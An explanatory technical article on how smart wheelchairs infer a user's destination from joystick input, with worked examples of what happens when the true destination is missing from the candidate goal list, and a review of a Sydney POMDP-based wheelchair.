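# Smart wheelchairs when the user's destination is missing from the list of goals

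## How a smart wheelchair guesses where its user is going

A smart wheelchair is a powered wheelchair with added sensors and a computer that can take over part of the driving. Most are built from an ordinary commercial chair, and some from a mobile robot with a seat on top. *CoNav Chair* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical build, in which a commercial chair is fitted with a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces, a stereo camera, a motion sensor and encoders that count wheel turns. These feed a laptop, which sends speed commands to the motors.

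People who might use a smart wheelchair often cannot drive a standard powered chair safely. Simpson, LoPresti and Cooper (2008), in *How many people would benefit from a smart wheelchair?*, cite a survey of 65 American clinicians who could not fit between 10 and 40 percent of the clients who wanted a powered chair with one, because poor motor control, sensory impairments or cognitive deficits made driving unsafe with every existing control. Cerebral palsy can cause spasticity or tremor, a stroke can leave someone unaware of half of the visual field, and a person with Alzheimer's disease may forget the way. *Development of a New Intelligent Joystick for People with Reduced Mobility* cites a clinical survey in which 40 percent of regular users found tasks such as going through an open door difficult, and almost 9 percent could not manage them without help.

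The input device also limits what the user can tell the chair. A joystick continuously transmits direction and speed, but not everyone can hold one. Some people steer by sucking and blowing on a straw, and with most of these devices a harder breath does not make the chair go faster. In *Context-Based Filtering for Assisted Brain-Actuated Wheelchair Driving*, Vanacker, Millán and colleagues (2007) used software that could identify three commands (forward, left and right) from electrical signals on the scalp, twice a second.

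In shared control, the user's commands and the chair's software jointly determine the chair's forward speed and turning speed. Argall (2016) points out in *Modular and Adaptive Wheelchair Automation* that users of assistive devices overwhelmingly prefer to keep as much control as they can, which favors shared control over full automation.

Estimating a destination from the joystick is still mostly laboratory work. Xu and colleagues note that most commercial powered chairs lack even basic sensors, and that some of the smart chairs on the market cost too much for wide use. The company WHILL runs self-driving chairs at selected airports. In *Towards Real-World Applications with an Autonomous Powered Wheelchair*, Arreghini, Giusti and colleagues (2026) still describe the autonomy of powered wheelchairs as limited, and in their own prototype the laptop sat where the user would.

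### Help with and without a destination

A smart wheelchair can give a good deal of help without knowing where its user is going. For example, LUCI, a commercial add-on, provides a collision-avoidance layer. *A Hybrid Multi-Goal Path Planning Framework for Powered Wheelchairs in Dynamic Environments* (2026) tested its planner on a chair equipped with LUCI, but with that layer switched off so that the planner had to avoid obstacles alone. Argall's safety check also needs no destination. The software projects the current command three seconds ahead, and if the projected path hits something, it gradually shifts control from the user to an obstacle-avoiding planner until the path is clear.

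Simpson and colleagues estimated that 1.39 to 2.13 million Americans could benefit from obstacle avoidance, and 0.97 to 1.70 million from a chair that navigates whole stretches by itself. The two groups overlap, and both figures are rough because they rest on the prevalence of diagnoses in a 2006 population and on the assumption that symptoms are no more common among wheelchair users than among other people with the same diagnosis.

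Collision avoidance alone is not enough when the user wants to work at a desk. They have to get their knees under it, but a plain safety layer treats the desk as an obstacle and brakes. *Tackling the duality of obstacles and targets in shared control systems* (Arditti, Habert and colleagues, 2024) uses table docking as its example of this conflict, in which the same object is both obstacle and target. Doorways are a milder case. The frame leaves little room on either side, so the chair should be square to the opening before it enters. Software can handle the alignment. Jain and Argall (2016) built a detector that finds safe, properly aligned docking positions at round and rectangular tables for a path planner to use as goals, but the planner still needs to know which table the user wants.

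The user can tell the wheelchair where to go, as in the CoNav Chair, where the user sets the destination on a map. This works less well for the people who need the most help. Vanacker and colleagues give the example of someone with multiple sclerosis who struggles to reach the right button in an array, and Argall notes that navigating menus through a straw is cumbersome. Smart wheelchairs can therefore use goal inference, which estimates the user's destination from joystick or other input and from the chair's position.

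### From the joystick to the motors

The usual method has six steps. Imagine a chair in a room with two doors, A and B.

The software starts with a list of possible destinations, called the candidate goal set and written $G$. For wheelchairs, Derry and Argall, in *A Probabilistic Representation of User Intent for Assistive Robots*, suggest doorways to pass through, tables to dock at and ramps for boarding a vehicle. Their simulated laboratory had four goals, two in doorways and two at desks. A list can come from a designer, a detector or the user's past trips.

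**Score each goal.** For every goal $g$ on the list, the software computes a likelihood: how probable the observed input would be if the user were heading for $g$. A common formula is

$$P(u_t \mid s_t, g) \propto e^{\beta\, Q_g(s_t, u_t)}$$

Here $u_t$ is the user's command at time $t$, and $s_t$ is the state of the chair, mainly its position and heading. $Q_g$ is higher the better the command serves goal $g$, for instance when the joystick push is closer to the direction a planner would choose. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to"; the omitted factor makes the probabilities of all possible commands add up to one. The constant $\beta$ sets how precisely the user is assumed to steer. At $\beta = 0$, every command is equally likely whatever the goal, so the joystick gives no information about the goal. At a high $\beta$, even a small deviation counts heavily against a goal, so $\beta$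 should be low for a user with a tremor.

**Apply Bayes' rule.** The belief $b_t(g)$ is the probability that the software assigns to goal $g$ at time $t$. Each new command updates it:

$$b_{t+1}(g) = \frac{P(u_t \mid s_t, g)\; b_t(g)}{\sum_{g' \in G} P(u_t \mid s_t, g')\; b_t(g')}$$

The numerator is the old belief in $g$ times the likelihood of the new command. The denominator is the sum of the same product over every goal $g'$ on the list, which makes the new beliefs sum to one. Suppose the beliefs in the two doors start at 0.5 each, and the user's push has likelihood 0.6 if the goal is door A and 0.2 if it is door B. The products are 0.30 and 0.10, and dividing each by their sum, 0.40, gives new beliefs of 0.75 and 0.25. A second push with the same likelihoods changes them to 0.9 and 0.1.

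Because evidence accumulates in this way, one shaky push does little harm, but the wheelchair is slow to adjust when the user changes their mind. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024) shows mathematically that this lag has no upper bound. In *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, Jain and Argall, who worked with a robot arm, counter the lag by assuming a 10 percent chance at every step that the user has switched to another goal on the list.

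If the software treated its own steering as evidence of where the user wants to go, it would reinforce its own guesses. Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, therefore update their robot arm's estimate of the human's goal from the human's commands alone. A likelihood that increases as the machine nears a goal can reintroduce this problem, since the assistance itself may have brought the machine closer.

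Argall gives each detected door a separate confidence between 0 and 1 instead of using Bayes' rule. When the door is more than one metre away, this confidence depends on how directly the chair is heading for it. Within one metre, distance matters more the closer the chair gets. The software then multiplies the result by the detector's confidence that the door exists. The scores need not add up to one, so all of them can be low at once. If no door's score is both above a threshold and clearly higher than the next best, the planner instead aims for a point three seconds ahead along the user's own course.

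The simplest rule is to help towards the goal with the highest belief. Jain and Argall measure confidence as the gap between the two highest beliefs, and withhold help while that gap is 0.3 or less. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) object to waiting for one goal to stand out, because that may not happen until the user has nearly arrived. They instead choose the action that is best on average across all the goals, with each goal weighted by its belief. If both doors are in the far wall, driving towards that wall helps whichever door the user wants.

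A planner then works out how to reach the destination. In Arreghini and colleagues' prototype, the software uses a laser to locate the chair on a saved map, searches for a route to the target position and orientation, and converts the route into forward and turning speeds. For a doorway, Argall gives the planner two points, one on each side of the frame, on a line at right angles to the opening. The chair faces the opening squarely once it reaches the first point, then drives through to the second.

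**Blend the commands.** Blending mixes the user's command with the planner's in a weighted sum:

$$m_t = \alpha\, u_t + (1 - \alpha)\, r_t$$

The user's command $u_t$, the planner's command $r_t$ and the command sent to the motors $m_t$ each consist of a forward speed and a turning speed. The weight $\alpha$ is the user's control authority, from 0 (none) to 1 (full control). If the user turns left at 0.3 radians per second, the planner proposes 0.1, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the chair turns left at 0.2. Many papers instead define $\alpha$ as the robot's share. Mullen and colleagues set theirs to 0.4, so the user's control authority was 0.6.

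How control is split between the user and the wheelchair often depends on the estimated probability of each goal. In Jain and Argall's scheme, the user has full control while the probabilities of the top two goals are close, but only a 0.3 share once they differ by more than 0.9. Giving the user less control when the estimate is more confident works well if the estimate is right, but Jain and Argall warn that help towards the wrong goal could be worse than none.

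### The closed-world assumption

All of this depends on the closed-world assumption that the user's true destination, $g^*$, is one of the listed goals, $G$. That is, $g^* \in G$ with probability one.

Papers on shared control openly assume that the user's goal is on a known list. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) states in one sentence that the possible goals form a discrete set and the user is after one of them. Its algorithm became a standard one, and the summary of it in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* begins with a pre-specified, finite list of goals. Mullen and colleagues allow goals anywhere in the robot's workspace, provided that the robot has their locations before the interaction starts. According to *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), prior work assumed a known set of goals, a model of how the user acts, and a model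 of how the machine moves. The most explicit recent statement is in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* by Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026). Their robot assumes that the human's true intent is among the selected goals and considers only those, so someone must first make sure that the true one is included. Much of this work concerns robot arms, but the same formulas apply to a wheelchair when the goals are doorways instead of objects to grasp.

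The assumption enters the mathematics in the denominator of Bayes' rule. That denominator should be the total probability of the user's command, whatever the destination. Written out in full, it has two parts:

$$P(u_t \mid s_t) = \sum_{g \in G} P(u_t \mid s_t, g)\, b_t(g) \;+\; P(u_t \mid s_t, g^* \notin G)\; P(g^* \notin G)$$

In this version, the beliefs in the listed goals add up to less than one, and the remainder, $P(g^* \notin G)$, is the probability that the user wants to go somewhere else. The closed-world assumption sets that remainder to zero, so the second part drops out and the software divides by a sum over the listed goals only.

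No later evidence can undo this, because Bayes' rule multiplies old beliefs by likelihoods, and zero times anything is zero. The division also discards information about how well the goals fit overall. Suppose the likelihoods for the two doors were 0.006 and 0.002 instead of 0.6 and 0.2. The push would be very unlikely under either door, yet the beliefs would still be 0.75 and 0.25. Because the likelihoods affect the beliefs only through their ratio, the chair's belief in a listed goal can rise while the user steers toward an off-list destination, a place the user wants to reach that is not in the candidate goal set.

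### Why designers accept a short list

Designers have good reasons to assume that the user's destination is on a list of goals, and the first is that users' pushes are imprecise. A review, *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), gives the example of a wheelchair facing several doorways, where a first push roughly towards one is enough for the software to infer that the user probably wants it. If two doors lie 40 degrees apart as seen from the chair, a push that is 10 degrees off still points closer to the intended door. If every spot on the floor were a candidate, the same error would point to a different spot.

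A list of destinations helps more when the user's input is more limited. Two reliable yes-or-no signals are enough to pick one of four destinations, but not to specify an arbitrary point in a building. Most wheelchairs controlled by brain signals accept only discrete commands or a choice among predefined destinations or paths, according to the survey of earlier systems in *Feasibility of Embodied Dynamics Based Bayesian Learning for Continuous Pursuit Motion Control* (2025).

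Computation is another reason to keep the list of goals short. The standard algorithm needs a way to rate each possible action for every goal, and it uses all of those ratings whenever the user's input changes. With four goals, this takes little computation. Mullen and colleagues could run their inference a thousand times a second because they rated actions by straight-line distance to the goal, but a wheelchair in a building has to get around walls, so it may need to plan a route to each possible goal. The computer also has to be affordable. Argall expected American insurers not to pay for such technology in the short term, and priced a basic add-on kit at $670, including $350 for computing.

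A listed goal can also include details that make the chair's help more useful. A doorway on the list has a position and an orientation, so the planner can line the chair up to pass through it. The planner could not do this if it knew only that the user was heading roughly left. For a long time there was also little alternative to fixed lists. Fu and colleagues, who want to do away with them, grant that they were "often practically necessary" because working out the relevant goals in an open-ended environment was intractable.

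How much the assumption matters depends on the user's surroundings. Simpson and colleagues judged that chairs that drive to a chosen destination best suit people who cannot plan or follow a route and who spend most of their time in the same controlled environment. For a care home resident who moves between bed, bathroom, dining table and lounge, a list of those four places may cover nearly every trip of the day.

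## A worked example: steering for a window that is not on the list

The numbers in this constructed example are calculated, not measured in a wheelchair trial. A wheelchair is in a room, and its candidate goal set contains two places, a door 30 degrees to the right of straight ahead (+30) and a desk 40 degrees to the left (−40). The user wants to sit by a window at +10, which is not in the set, and steers straight for it.

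Suppose the software scores each input with

$$P(u \mid g) \propto e^{5 \cos d}$$

where $u$ is the bearing of the joystick push and $d$ is the angle between the push and the direction of goal $g$. The cosine is 1 for a push straight at the goal, 0 for a push at right angles to it and −1 for a push directly away. The constant 5 takes the place of $\beta$ and allows for an unsteady hand, with a typical error of about 25 degrees.

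The cosine makes sense because a short step at an angle $d$ to a goal shortens the distance to it by the length of the step times $\cos d$. *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (Brooks and Szafir) and *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) both score a user's commands to a robot arm by how much closer the commands would bring the arm to each goal.

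### From 50 to 99 percent in three inputs

The push at +10 is 20 degrees from the door and 50 degrees from the desk. The formula gives about 110 for the door and 25 for the desk, so each such push multiplies the odds in favor of the door by 4.4. The belief in the door starts at 50 percent and rises to 82 percent after one push, 95 after two and 99 after three.

Liu and colleagues ran their system at 30 steps a second, so three inputs take a tenth of a second of steady steering. The chair barely moves in that time, so the example can hold the bearings fixed. But the software counts three readings of one push as three separate pieces of evidence because, as Mullen and colleagues state, the update treats a user's inputs as independent of one another for a given goal. Lowering the constant from 5 to 0.5 only slows the rise, and the belief still reaches 99 percent after thirty inputs, or one second.

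If the window were on the list as a third goal, and the system started with equal belief in all three, the same three inputs would bring its belief to 71 percent for the window, 29 percent for the door and less than 1 percent for the desk.

### A correction that counts for the desk

The chair now helps the user towards the door. Suppose that it turns in proportion to the bearing of the command, so that blending two commands averages their bearings, and that the user's control authority is 0.2. Liu and colleagues let the user's authority fall as low as that when their robot is confident and close to the inferred goal. The chair's heading is then

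$$0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 30 = 26$$

The user is steering at +10 degrees, but the chair is heading at +26 degrees. After three metres on that course, it is about 80 centimetres to the right of the line to the window.

To go straight to the window, the user has to push in a direction that brings the average back to +10. That direction is −70, since 0.2 × (−70) + 0.8 × 30 = 10. It is 80 degrees to the left of the window, and even 30 degrees to the left of the desk.

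But the software also uses this push as evidence. The push is 30 degrees from the desk and 100 degrees from the door, so it favors the desk by a factor of about 180. The odds shift from 86 to 1 for the door to about 2 to 1 for the desk, which now has a belief of 68 percent. If the software updates its belief before it moves the chair, it immediately steers towards the desk, and the heading becomes 0.2 × (−70) + 0.8 × (−40) = −46. The push that should have taken the chair to the window turns it far to the left. If the user then steers at +10 again, that one input returns the door to 68 percent.

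The figure of −70 assumes that the chair averages bearings. If it adds velocity vectors of equal length instead, the user cannot bring the heading closer to the window than +15.5 while the help still points at the door, because the user's vector, weighted at one fifth, is too short to turn the chair further.

### Confidence without fit

For any push, the change in the logarithm of the odds of door against desk is

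$$5\left[\cos(u - 30^\circ) - \cos(u + 40^\circ)\right] = 5.74\, \sin(u + 5^\circ)$$

This is zero at −5, halfway between the two goals. Any push to the right of that line is evidence for the door, unless it is nearly straight backwards. The window at +10 is on the door's side, so steering toward it is evidence for the door, however long the user does it.

The formula compares the listed goals only with each other, so a push that fits all of them badly can still raise the belief in one. A single push straight at the door raises the belief in the door from 50 to 96 percent, while a single push at +120, at right angles to the door, raises it from 50 to 99 percent. The second push fits the door badly, but it fits the desk so much worse that the belief in the door rises more.

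In the window example, checking how well a single input fits the listed goals would not have helped much either, because a user with an unsteady hand who wanted the door would often be 20 degrees off.

A wrong belief therefore pulls the chair towards the listed goal that best matches the input, which is not necessarily the one closest to the user's real destination. If the desk and the window are each two metres from the chair and the door is six metres away, the desk is 1.7 metres from the window and the door is 4.2 metres from it. The chair still heads for the door because the cosine formula uses only angles. Other formulas include distance. Mullen and colleagues use the squared distance to the goal, so the same angular error counts three times as heavily against a goal six metres away as against one two metres away.

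Robot arms can also pull towards a listed goal when the user wants something else. In a demonstration in *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021), the user wanted to open a drawer, but the robot's list held only a notepad and a roll of tape. The robot mistook the start of the movement for a reach towards the notepad and pulled the arm towards it. When the user kept steering towards the drawer, the opposing commands left the arm stuck. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) reports a similar pull towards a listed goal near the user's path. Its method avoids this by returning control to the user when no listed goal explains the input well.

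### Three ways to act on the belief

The harm depends on how the chair uses its estimate of the user's goal. A chair that always helps towards the most probable goal is already steering for the door after the first input.

A more cautious design helps only above a confidence threshold. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) proposed the general principle that confidence in the prediction should determine how much the robot assists. Brooks and Szafir's arm starts to help once a goal passes 50 percent, which with only two goals is the same as helping the top one unless they are tied. In the example, a threshold of 90 percent delays help until the second input, and one of 99.9 percent delays it until the fifth. Thresholds protect users whose inputs point to different goals at different moments. But the user who wants the window steers consistently, so confidence in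 a listed goal eventually passes any threshold below 100 percent.

The third design, hindsight optimization, is Javdani and colleagues' method of averaging over all the goals. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* starts from a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way of planning when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the user's goal. An ideal plan is too much to compute because it would have to account for every future action, every input the user might give in response, and everything those inputs might reveal.

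Hindsight optimization makes the problem manageable by assuming that the goal will become known immediately after the next action. The software then needs only one number for each action and goal: the cost $C_g(s_t, r)$ of taking action $r$ now and following the best route to $g$ from there. It chooses the action with the lowest average cost:

$$r_t = \arg\min_r \sum_{g \in G} b_t(g)\, C_g(s_t, r)$$

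At the next step the goal is still unknown, so the software updates the belief and repeats the calculation. The cost can also depend on the user's command, which lets a designer penalize overriding the user. Because the method assumes the goal will become known whatever the wheelchair does, it gives no credit for waiting or for moving in a way that would reveal more about the goal. Like the belief, the sum leaves out destinations that are not on the list.

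In the example, let the cost be the remaining distance. At a belief of 50 percent each, the best direction is −5, midway between the door and the desk. At 82 percent for the door it is +19, and at 99 percent it is +29, almost straight at the door. Mullen and colleagues blend this kind of action with the user's command, and the same can be done here. For the four inputs of the example, the chair's heading would be as follows, with a control authority of 0.2 whenever the chair helps:

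| User's input | Belief in the door | Help the top goal | Help only above 90% | Minimize expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 82% | +26 | +10 | +17 |
| +10 | 95% | +26 | +26 | +24 |
| +10 | 99% | +26 | +26 | +26 |
| −70 | 32% | −46 | −70 | −29 |

Hindsight optimization turns away from the window more gradually, and it reacts least to the correction. By the third input it does the same as the other two designs, because 99 percent of the weight in its average is on one goal. The threshold design has a different problem after the correction. Neither goal is above 90 percent any more, so the design stops helping, and the user's exaggerated push goes to the motors at full strength.

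### When the wrong belief does no harm

Suppose the window is beyond the door, in the next room. The chair then infers the wrong destination, but the user still has to go through the door and benefits from help lining up with the frame. The harm begins where the user's route and the chair's route separate. Until then, all three designs can help, and the top-goal design helps soonest.

The designs behave differently when the window is at −5, in line with the midpoint between door and desk. Steady steering towards it keeps the belief at 50 percent indefinitely, so the threshold design does not intervene. Hindsight optimization steers towards −5, which is correct only by coincidence. The top-goal design has to break a tie, and a slight tremor is enough to send it towards the door or the desk.

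Hindsight optimization does not produce this lucky result in general. When the cost is the remaining distance and there are no obstacles, it always steers in a direction between the listed goals. If the list held a door at +30 and a cupboard at +60, it could not steer toward a window at +10, whatever probabilities it assigned to those two goals.

Control authority also affects the outcome. With an authority of 0.6, the chair in the original example would head for +18, and the user could easily bring it back to +10 with a push at about −3. That push is still to the right of the dividing line at −5, so the chair's mistaken belief in the door would keep rising while the chair drove straight to the window the user wanted.

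### Why the user may not notice

The user feels only the chair's motion, so they cannot tell whether a heading 16 degrees to the right of the intended one comes from the system inferring that the door is the goal, from obstacle avoidance, or from a clumsy push. *Towards explainable shared control using augmented reality* (Zolotas and Demiris, 2019) points out that shared control can confuse or frustrate users when their actions do not produce the response they intended.

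Liu and colleagues tested whether people could tell from a robot's motion which goal it had inferred. Twenty people steered a dot across a screen towards one of two targets, and the program paused halfway to question them. With standard assistance, they said the robot had understood them in only 38 of 100 trials. They correctly identified the goal it had inferred in 54, close to what guessing would give. The experimenters had deliberately made the task ambiguous by placing the targets about two degrees apart, as seen from the start. A door and a desk 70 degrees apart should be easier to distinguish, but a door and a window on the same wall may not be.

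### Showing the belief

A display can show the user the chair's guess. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, had 25 people move objects with a robot arm that inferred which object they wanted. Some versions of the interface drew a box around the inferred object or spoke its name, and others showed the robot's confidence in every candidate. Every version increased the share of time the robot's guess was right and reduced the number of times it changed. Showing confidence in every candidate had no consistent advantage over showing only the top guess.

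These gains came from tasks in which the right object was among the candidates, so users who saw a wrong guess could steer until the right one appeared. In the window example, the user would see a marker on the door and know early that the chair had guessed wrong, which is useful if they can switch the assistance off. Steering would only move the marker to the desk. A display of the chair's full belief would show "door 99 percent, desk 1 percent", with no entry for anywhere else.

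Brooks and Szafir found that marking the goal may not be enough even when the goal is on the list. Their 27 participants grasped objects with a robot arm while wearing an augmented reality headset, which overlays graphics on the real scene. Without graphics, they left the controls alone for 33 percent of the movement. With a sphere around the inferred goal, the figure was 39 percent, which was not a significant difference. With both the sphere and the planned path, it rose to 58 percent. For an off-list destination, a path curving away to the door would be a clearer warning than a marker, but the study measured willingness to hand over control, not how quickly people spotted mistakes.

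Evidence from an actual wheelchair is less encouraging. *Head-Mounted Augmented Reality for Explainable Robotic Wheelchair Assistance*, by Zolotas, Elsdon and Demiris, tested a headset that showed able-bodied drivers a green arrow for their own command and a red one for the corrected command. The chair avoided obstacles but did not infer goals. Many drivers misunderstood the arrows and asked whether they should try to match the red one. Of the 16 participants, those given the graphics took longer in every round, including the last, when nobody saw them, so differences between the drivers may account for part of the gap. In the window example, the arrows would point to +10 and +26, showing that the chair was overriding the user but not why.

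Touch can alert a user who is looking elsewhere. Mullen and colleagues' wristband squeezes the wrist and vibrates when the robot needs guidance. The trigger is the expected loss, which is how much worse the robot's chosen action is than the best action for each goal, averaged over the goals and weighted by the robot's belief in each. This loss is large when the likely goals require different movements. Measured as lost progress towards the goal, it falls from 0.18 before the first input of the window example to less than 0.01 after the third, so the wristband would stop signalling as the chair became confident about the wrong place.

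Liu and colleagues instead make the assistance show more clearly which goal the robot has inferred. Their robot adds a bonus for movements that would be much more probable if the user wanted that goal than if they wanted any other goal on the list. With this bonus, participants identified the inferred goal in 96 to 99 percent of on-screen trials. In a separate test with a robot arm, users' control effort fell by 27 percent, but the movements took 12 percent longer. In the window example, the movement that best distinguishes the door from the desk is at +85, so a chair with this bonus would swing out to the right of the door. The user would notice the mistake sooner, but the chair would be further from the line to the window. Liu and colleagues did not test confident wrong guesses, but they warn that revealing motion could make such guesses harder for the user to ignore.

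Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, concluded from studies with a robot arm that people who can see the robot's belief about their goal intervene more when it is wrong and let go when it is right. Their robot therefore treats a released joystick as confirmation and gradually increases its share of control. This is sensible when the right goal is on the list. But a user who wants the window might also let go, from fatigue or because every correction has failed, and a chair with the same rule would then drive on to the door.

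## The Sydney wheelchair that learned six destinations

A list of destinations drawn from the user's own habits should have fewer gaps than one a designer writes. Taha, Valls Miró and Dissanayake (2008) built their list this way at the University of Technology Sydney, in *POMDP-based Long-term User Intention Prediction for Wheelchair Navigation*. They reasoned that people who need an assistive chair mostly travel between a known set of places, such as the bathroom, the kitchen and the television room. Their software logs the user's trips and picks out the places that matter. Later it predicts from a few joystick pushes which of those places the user is heading for, anywhere on an office floor. *Intention Driven Assistive Wheelchair Navigation*, by the same three researchers, describes the same system with a more detailed reward scheme and two driving modes.

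### Planning with a hidden destination

The model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the kind of planning problem with a hidden part that hindsight optimization simplifies. The designer lists the possible states of the world, the actions the machine can take and the observations it can receive, and specifies what each action does, how probable each observation is in each state, and how many points each action earns. A solver then computes a policy, a rule that gives, for every possible belief, the action with the highest expected total of points. Later points count for less in this total.

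In the Sydney chair, a state combines where the chair is with where the user wants to go. The researchers manually entered a map of 49 rooms, open spaces and corridor junctions. Six of these locations are also destinations, which gives 49 × 6 = 294 states, such as "chair at location 22, user bound for location 30". A positioning system locates the chair, so only six states are possible at any moment, one for each destination.

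The chair can go north, south, east or west to the next location on the map, or do nothing. A separate navigation program steers and avoids obstacles between locations. The joystick gives five possible observations: up, down, left, right and no input. After each reading, the software uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each of the six listed destinations. The likelihood is the probability that a user heading for a given destination would give that reading at the chair's current location. The full POMDP formula also sums over all the states the chair might have come from, but that step is unnecessary here because the location is certain and every move has a fixed result.

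The software gets these likelihoods from a log of the pushes the user made at each location on the way to each destination, and from a calibration of how often this user pushes the wrong way. For their test, Taha and colleagues set the error rates at 10 percent for up, 5 for down, 15 for right, 10 for left and 20 for no input.

A move that reaches the destination earns 100 points, and an ordinary move loses one. Only the six destinations can earn the 100 points. The more detailed scheme adds up to 10 points for following the user's preferred route. If the user took a certain corridor on eight of ten past trips from a junction to the kitchen, that corridor earns 8 points on the way to the kitchen.

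The solver took about ten hours to compute the policy on a desktop computer of the time. A seventh destination would raise the number of states to 343 and require a new policy, so a user could not add a destination while travelling to it.

### How a place gets onto the list

Only rooms and open spaces where the user stays long enough are listed as destinations. Taha and colleagues suggest that a few minutes is generally enough, but they don't fix a limit. A junction can be on the chair's route but cannot be a destination.

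On the user's first day in a new building, the log is empty and every destination is off-list. Later the list includes everyday places, but it still lacks any room the user didn't visit while the software was logging, such as a clinic they attend once a year. It also lacks places where the user never stays long, such as a letterbox or water cooler, even though they might stop there every day. Lowering the minimum stay would add more of these places, but it would also add spots where the user only waited for a lift.

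A log of past trips also reflects what the user's previous chair could do. If a narrow doorway has always kept someone out of the kitchen, the kitchen will not be in the log, even though a smart wheelchair would help most at that doorway.

The map also limits the possible destinations, because its locations are whole rooms and junctions. Even a listed room has no separate entries for the window and the desk inside it.

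### The test on 289 trips

Taha and colleagues simulated the trips of an imaginary user, including the joystick errors, instead of testing the listing rule on a real person's log. They tested the policy on trips from the same simulated data. For each trip, the software was given the starting point and assigned equal probability to all six destinations. It then received the joystick readings one at a time, updated the probabilities after each and moved the simulated chair. A trip counted as a success if the chair was at the intended destination after the last reading, and all 289 trips succeeded.

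This is good evidence that the policy can identify the intended destination among six places from unsteady input, at least on the trips used to build the model. New trips to the same six places would have been a harder test. The test could not show how the policy behaves when the destination is off the list, because the list and the test came from the same data. Any room where the simulated user stayed long enough was already on the list.

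Both papers include a table of three sample trips, two of which end somewhere other than the six destinations (locations 1, 6, 26, 30, 31 and 38). One goes from the lab at location 26 to an office at location 23, and the other goes to a meeting room at location 44. The table probably only illustrates how the software stores a trip, but offices and meeting rooms are ordinary places for an office worker to want to go.

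Taha and colleagues also describe three runs with a real wheelchair, one to location 30 and two to location 26. Both locations are on the list. They say that one user made all three runs, and that they were waiting for ethics approval to run trials in a nursing home.

### A derivation: the user wants an unlisted storeroom

The following example is derived from the published model, and Taha and colleagues did not observe it. It uses an invented floor plan, treats joystick directions as directions on the map, and assumes the user's errors are split evenly among the four wrong readings. The exact percentages depend on that last assumption, because the papers do not specify how the errors are distributed.

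The chair is at a junction. A storeroom to the left is on the map but not on the list, and it has no other exit. Four of the listed destinations are straight ahead and two are to the right. All six are equally probable so far. The user pushes left.

None of the six destinations calls for a left turn here, so the software can only treat the left push as an error. A user who wants to go straight ahead makes an error 10 percent of the time, and 2.5 percent of their inputs are a mistaken left. For a user who wants to go right, those figures are 15 percent and 3.75 percent. The push therefore multiplies the odds of the destinations on the right by 1.5, which raises their combined probability from 33 to 43 percent. If the chair waits and the user keeps pushing left, that probability reaches 85 percent after six pushes. It rises only because this user makes more mistakes when trying to go right.

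The wheelchair in the window example mixed the user's push into its motion. The Sydney chair uses the joystick only as evidence of the user's destination, so the user's control authority in the blending formula would be zero.

An exactly optimal policy would never send the chair into the storeroom either, whatever the belief. The chair would lose a point driving in and another driving out, and would gain none inside. The user might reveal more about their destination in the meantime, but the chair could learn as much by waiting at the junction.

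The chair's next move depends on the driving mode. In the first mode, the chair needs an input at every location and stops if it has received none by the time it arrives. The user can therefore let go of the joystick to make the chair stop at the junction outside the storeroom and stay there, but they cannot complete the last few metres. Their next push will either leave the chair where it is or send it towards a listed destination.

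The second mode is for people who find the joystick hard to use. The chair takes its starting belief from the log of past trips from the same place, and prompts the user only when several probable destinations require different moves. In one real run, the user gave only two inputs. The chair paused for one of them at location 28, where four destinations in different directions were still probable.

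Suppose that 90 percent of past trips from the user's starting point went to the places straight ahead. The user pushes left at the junction. This lowers the estimated probability of those places only to 86 percent, and the chair drives on past the storeroom. Letting go of the joystick does not stop the chair, because "no input" is just one of the five joystick readings. The user then pushes back towards the junction.

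From the chair's new position, the two destinations on the right also lie back that way, so this push is strong evidence for them, and the belief in them jumps from 14 to 86 percent. The chair turns round. When it reaches the junction, the user pushes left again, but the belief in the right-hand destinations rises to 90 percent and the chair continues to the right, directly away from the storeroom.

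In this second mode, the wheelchair can fail to recognize even a listed destination. If the log contains no trip from the user's current location to the bathroom, the bathroom may start with a probability of zero, and steering cannot raise it. A small minimum probability for every listed place would prevent this, but it would not help with the storeroom, which is not on the list.

Taha and colleagues stress that the user "remains in complete control of the system" while the chair is moving. They compare the user and the chair to a rider and a horse, where the rider chooses the way and the horse avoids small obstacles. This description is fair when the user wants to go to one of the six places. A user who wants to go to the storeroom can influence which of the six the chair heads for, but cannot refuse all of them.

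In *A novel shared position control method for robot navigation*, Sinyukov and Padır list the restriction to predefined destinations as one drawback of earlier POMDP-based wheelchairs. A later Sydney system used no map.

### Other ways to build the list

Carlson and Demiris, in *Collaborative Control for a Robotic Wheelchair*, suggest that the user, a therapist or a family member could enter the list of targets by hand. That person can add a place before the user's first visit, when it would not yet appear in a log. The list will still lack any destination they don't foresee.

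Their chair is also more tolerant of gaps in the list, because it does not force its confidence in the targets to add up to one. It gives each target a separate score,

$$C = e^{-D}\, e^{-\frac{2}{\pi}\,|\Delta|}$$

where $D$ is the distance to the target and $\Delta$ is the angle, in radians, between the chair's heading and the direction of the target. If no score is above 0.2, the software adds no steering towards a target. Above that, the highest-scoring target wins, and the score itself becomes the chair's share of the steering. A chair that is 60 percent confident leaves the user a control authority of 0.4.

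If the distances are in metres, a user driving straight for a doorway gets no help until the chair is 1.6 metres away. An off-list destination in the middle of the floor is therefore no problem. Closer to a doorway, the chair can start helping a user who isn't heading for it. At one metre, it begins to help even if it is heading 55 degrees to the side of the door. At half a metre, a chair driving past at right angles scores 0.22, which is just enough to trigger help.

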